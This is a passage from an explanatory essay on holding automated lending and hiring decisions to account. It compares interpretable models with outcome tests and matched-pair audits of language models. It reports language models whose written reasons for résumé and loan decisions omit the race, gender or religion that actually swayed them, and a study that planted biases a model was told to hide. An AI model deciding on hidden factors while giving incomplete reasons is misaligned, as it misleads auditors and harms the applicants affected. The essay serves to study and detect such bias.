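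Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so publishing it should encourage people to become better borrowers. This argument holds for paying off debt but is weaker for facts that people can misreport, since an applicant who hides a recent move hasn't become a safer borrower.

Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stronger one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The ban would depend heavily on the meaning of "equally accurate". Alcarva's lender could keep its neural network by pointing to the 0.058 gap in AUC, unless someone built a better interpretable model. The reporting rule would be easier to enforce.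 The lender would have to try interpretable models and publish the gap, and a supervisor could then ask whether the extra accuracy justified using a black box.

Rudin accepts that images, speech and text are harder. She describes neural networks for images that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples and add up the similarities. One identifies a sparrow by matching its head and throat to those of other sparrows. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, but a reader sees the reasons for only one picture at a time. She agrees that very complex models have an advantage in generating language.

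A model can also be interpretable in form but too long to read. Rudin gives the example of a lender with hundreds of possible grounds for refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". A refused applicant needs to see only one ground that applies to her, because it will be a true and sufficient reason. This would serve Dana well. But a supervisor would have to read hundreds of rules and need a summary to find the ones that matter.

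### Measuring decisions instead

An outcome test skips the explanation and counts what the system does. The simplest version compares selection rates, which are the shares of each group that get the favourable decision:

selection rate = people approved ÷ people who applied

disparate-impact ratio = selection rate of the disadvantaged group ÷ selection rate of the other group

A common rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. Error rates add what happened afterwards. For a lender, one useful measure is

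wrongful-refusal rate = people refused who would have repaid ÷ all people who would have repaid

Suppose again that all 20 of the toy lender's recent movers belong to an ethnic minority of 100 people, who otherwise have the same payment records and incomes as everyone else. The table uses the two earlier scenarios, in which the 0.50 for a recent move is either right or a mistake.

| Measure | Minority (100 people) | Everyone else (900 people) |
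|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 80% | 100% |
| Wrongful-refusal rate if the 0.50 is right | 5 of 65, or 7.7% | 0% |
| Wrongful-refusal rate if the 0.50 is a mistake | 15 of 75, or 20% | 0% |

The selection rates differ by 20 points in both scenarios, whatever explanation the lender offers. The error rates measure how much of the harm falls on people who would have repaid. Since the lender never lends to recent movers, it would have to approve some of them as an experiment, or find out how they repaid other lenders, to calculate the error rates.

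Matched pairs test whether one trait affects the decision. The analyst makes two versions of each case that differ only in that trait, and runs both:

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the first version succeeds, and c is the number in which only the second does. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the difference:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

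A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

If an auditor changes only the ethnicity on the toy lender's 1,000 records, no decision changes, because the model doesn't use ethnicity. Changing only the address reverses every decision, as the lender's effect curve showed. Together with the selection rates, these results show that the minority is worse off because of the address rule.

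### What outcome tests leave out

The auditor found that cause only because they thought to check the address. A gap in selection rates doesn't show which input produced it, so an auditor facing hundreds of inputs may still need a summary to decide what to test.

Knowing that a gap exists also doesn't show how to repair it, as Amsterdam learned when its correction reversed the bias. An outcome test covers only the cases that somebody tried. If the auditor compares applicants who moved eight months ago with those who moved two years ago, the result doesn't show how the model treats those who moved 13 months ago, while an additive model's curve would.

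In a position paper, Afroogh and colleagues nevertheless put verification ahead of explanation. They propose that qualified experts certify a system by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real results, without having to explain its inner workings. Such testing would probably have caught the bias in the health software that underrated Black patients' needs, but it would have caught the asthma problem only if the experts had trusted medical knowledge over the recorded deaths.

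Outcome tests are necessary even for interpretable models. Alcarva's logistic regression left out sensitive attributes, yet its disparate-impact ratio for a marginalised group was 0.67. Among creditworthy applicants, that group's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower. As in Amsterdam, reading the model couldn't have revealed this, because group membership wasn't an input. The neural network was worse, with a ratio of 0.58, but a technique that trains a model to make group membership harder to infer from its output raised the ratio to 0.84 while keeping an AUC of 0.765. Someone choosing a model only for its readability would have missed this option, which had a smaller disparity and a higher AUC than the uncorrected logistic regression.

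Rudin thinks even readable models need testing. She wants the US government to extend its existing tests of facial recognition to other high-stakes algorithms and publish the results.

### Language models that screen people

Large language models can read a whole job application or loan file and recommend a decision. They have no fixed list of inputs to rank, because the same fact can appear in many different words or not at all. Shuffling sentences between résumés would produce nonsense, and a word's effect depends on the words around it. The models are also much too complicated for a person to read. Matched pairs still work, because an analyst can change one detail of a document and leave the rest alone.

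Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with real résumés, changing the names to suggest a different race or gender. All the prompts included an instruction to avoid bias. In a simple test, the instruction kept gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

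A language model can also write out reasons for its decision, but reading them may not reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined the reasons Claude 4 Sonnet gave for its decisions on 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender had reversed the decision, and none of them mentioned race or gender.

Removing names wouldn't solve the problem, since mentioning a historically Black college had a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points by finding and neutralising the patterns inside the models that correspond to race and gender. This requires access to a model's internal workings.

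Analysts still have to decide which details to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate this step:

1. One language model reads about 30 sample cases and suggests factors that might affect decisions.
2. It writes two versions of each case, one with the factor and one without.
3. The model under test decides both, and McNemar's test checks for a difference.
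4. Another model reads the written reasons in the pairs whose decisions differed, to see whether they cite the factor.

Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an "unverbalized bias" if its effect is statistically significant and no more than 30% of the reasons given when the decision changed cite it. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two of Google's Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 points more often, an effect few auditors would have thought to test for.

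Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by planting biases in a model. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases that they had told the model to hide. However, it can't find a factor that the first model doesn't suggest, and the rewritten cases sometimes differ in more than the intended detail. A filter for this problem rejected 42% of the suggested factors.

### How quickly the results change

In the largest of these studies, the results depended heavily on the version of the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications, with one name in each pair suggesting a Black candidate and the other a white candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, offered an interview to only the white candidate in 953 pairs and to only the Black candidate in 443. This gap of 2.12 percentage points, or (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, is statistically significant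 (McNemar's test statistic is about 186, and the 5% threshold is 3.84). All the models released from 2024 onwards either had no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points.

The gap can hide most of the changes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the 3.01-point gap, but its decisions differed in 3,643 pairs (15%). About four fifths of these differences cancelled out. Gao and colleagues had turned off random variation in the outputs, so the names probably caused most of the changes. A small average doesn't help an applicant who lost an interview because of her name, so a report should give b and c as well as the gap.

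Testing different outputs from the same model may also give different results. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation. In all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, the average salary estimate was higher for men's versions, by 1% to 2.8%. The kinds of jobs suggested differed much less by gender, though the models suggested management slightly more often for men.

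Part of the pay gap came from wording, because the men's versions used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 300 résumés with four of the models, changing only the name, title and pronouns. Three models in the recruiter's role and one in the expert's role then gave the male version a significantly higher salary. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews, so an employer who tested only interview decisions could miss a pay gap that favours men.

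Regular retesting is therefore important. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) calls matched applications the gold standard for showing that discrimination causes a difference, because the comparison is part of the design. It also warns that building dozens of versions of an application for every type of job, and again whenever the model changes, is too slow for the pace at which companies release software. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested dates from April 2026, so an employer using a later one has to run its own test.

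### Choosing the evidence

The table matches common accountability questions to the evidence that answers them best.

| Question | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system refuse some groups more often? | Selection rates by group | Why, and whether the refusals were mistaken |
| Does it make more mistakes about some groups? | Error rates by group, using outcomes that the system didn't influence | Which part of the model to repair |
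| Does a particular trait change decisions? | Matched pairs run on the deployed model | The effect of related traits that nobody changed |
| Which inputs drive decisions, if nobody has a suspicion yet? | An interpretable model, or a summary of a black box's decisions checked by direct tests | Whether using those inputs is justified |
| Does an input push the score in a dangerous direction? | An additive model's curve, or an effect curve, read by an expert | Whether the recorded outcomes can be trusted |
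| How many people does a rule affect? | Counts over the people the system was used on | What will happen when the population changes |
| Does the model predict the right thing? | Its documentation, and a separate measure of what it should predict | How it uses its inputs |
| Is a black box necessary? | The accuracy of several interpretable models on the same data | How much accuracy is worth giving up |
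| Are a language model's stated reasons complete? | Matched pairs, compared with the reasons it wrote | Factors that nobody tested |
| Why was this person refused? | Their own record, run again with one fact changed | How the system treats everyone else |
| Is a rule fair to the people it affects? | Evidence about those people, and a justification that they can challenge | The value judgement itself |
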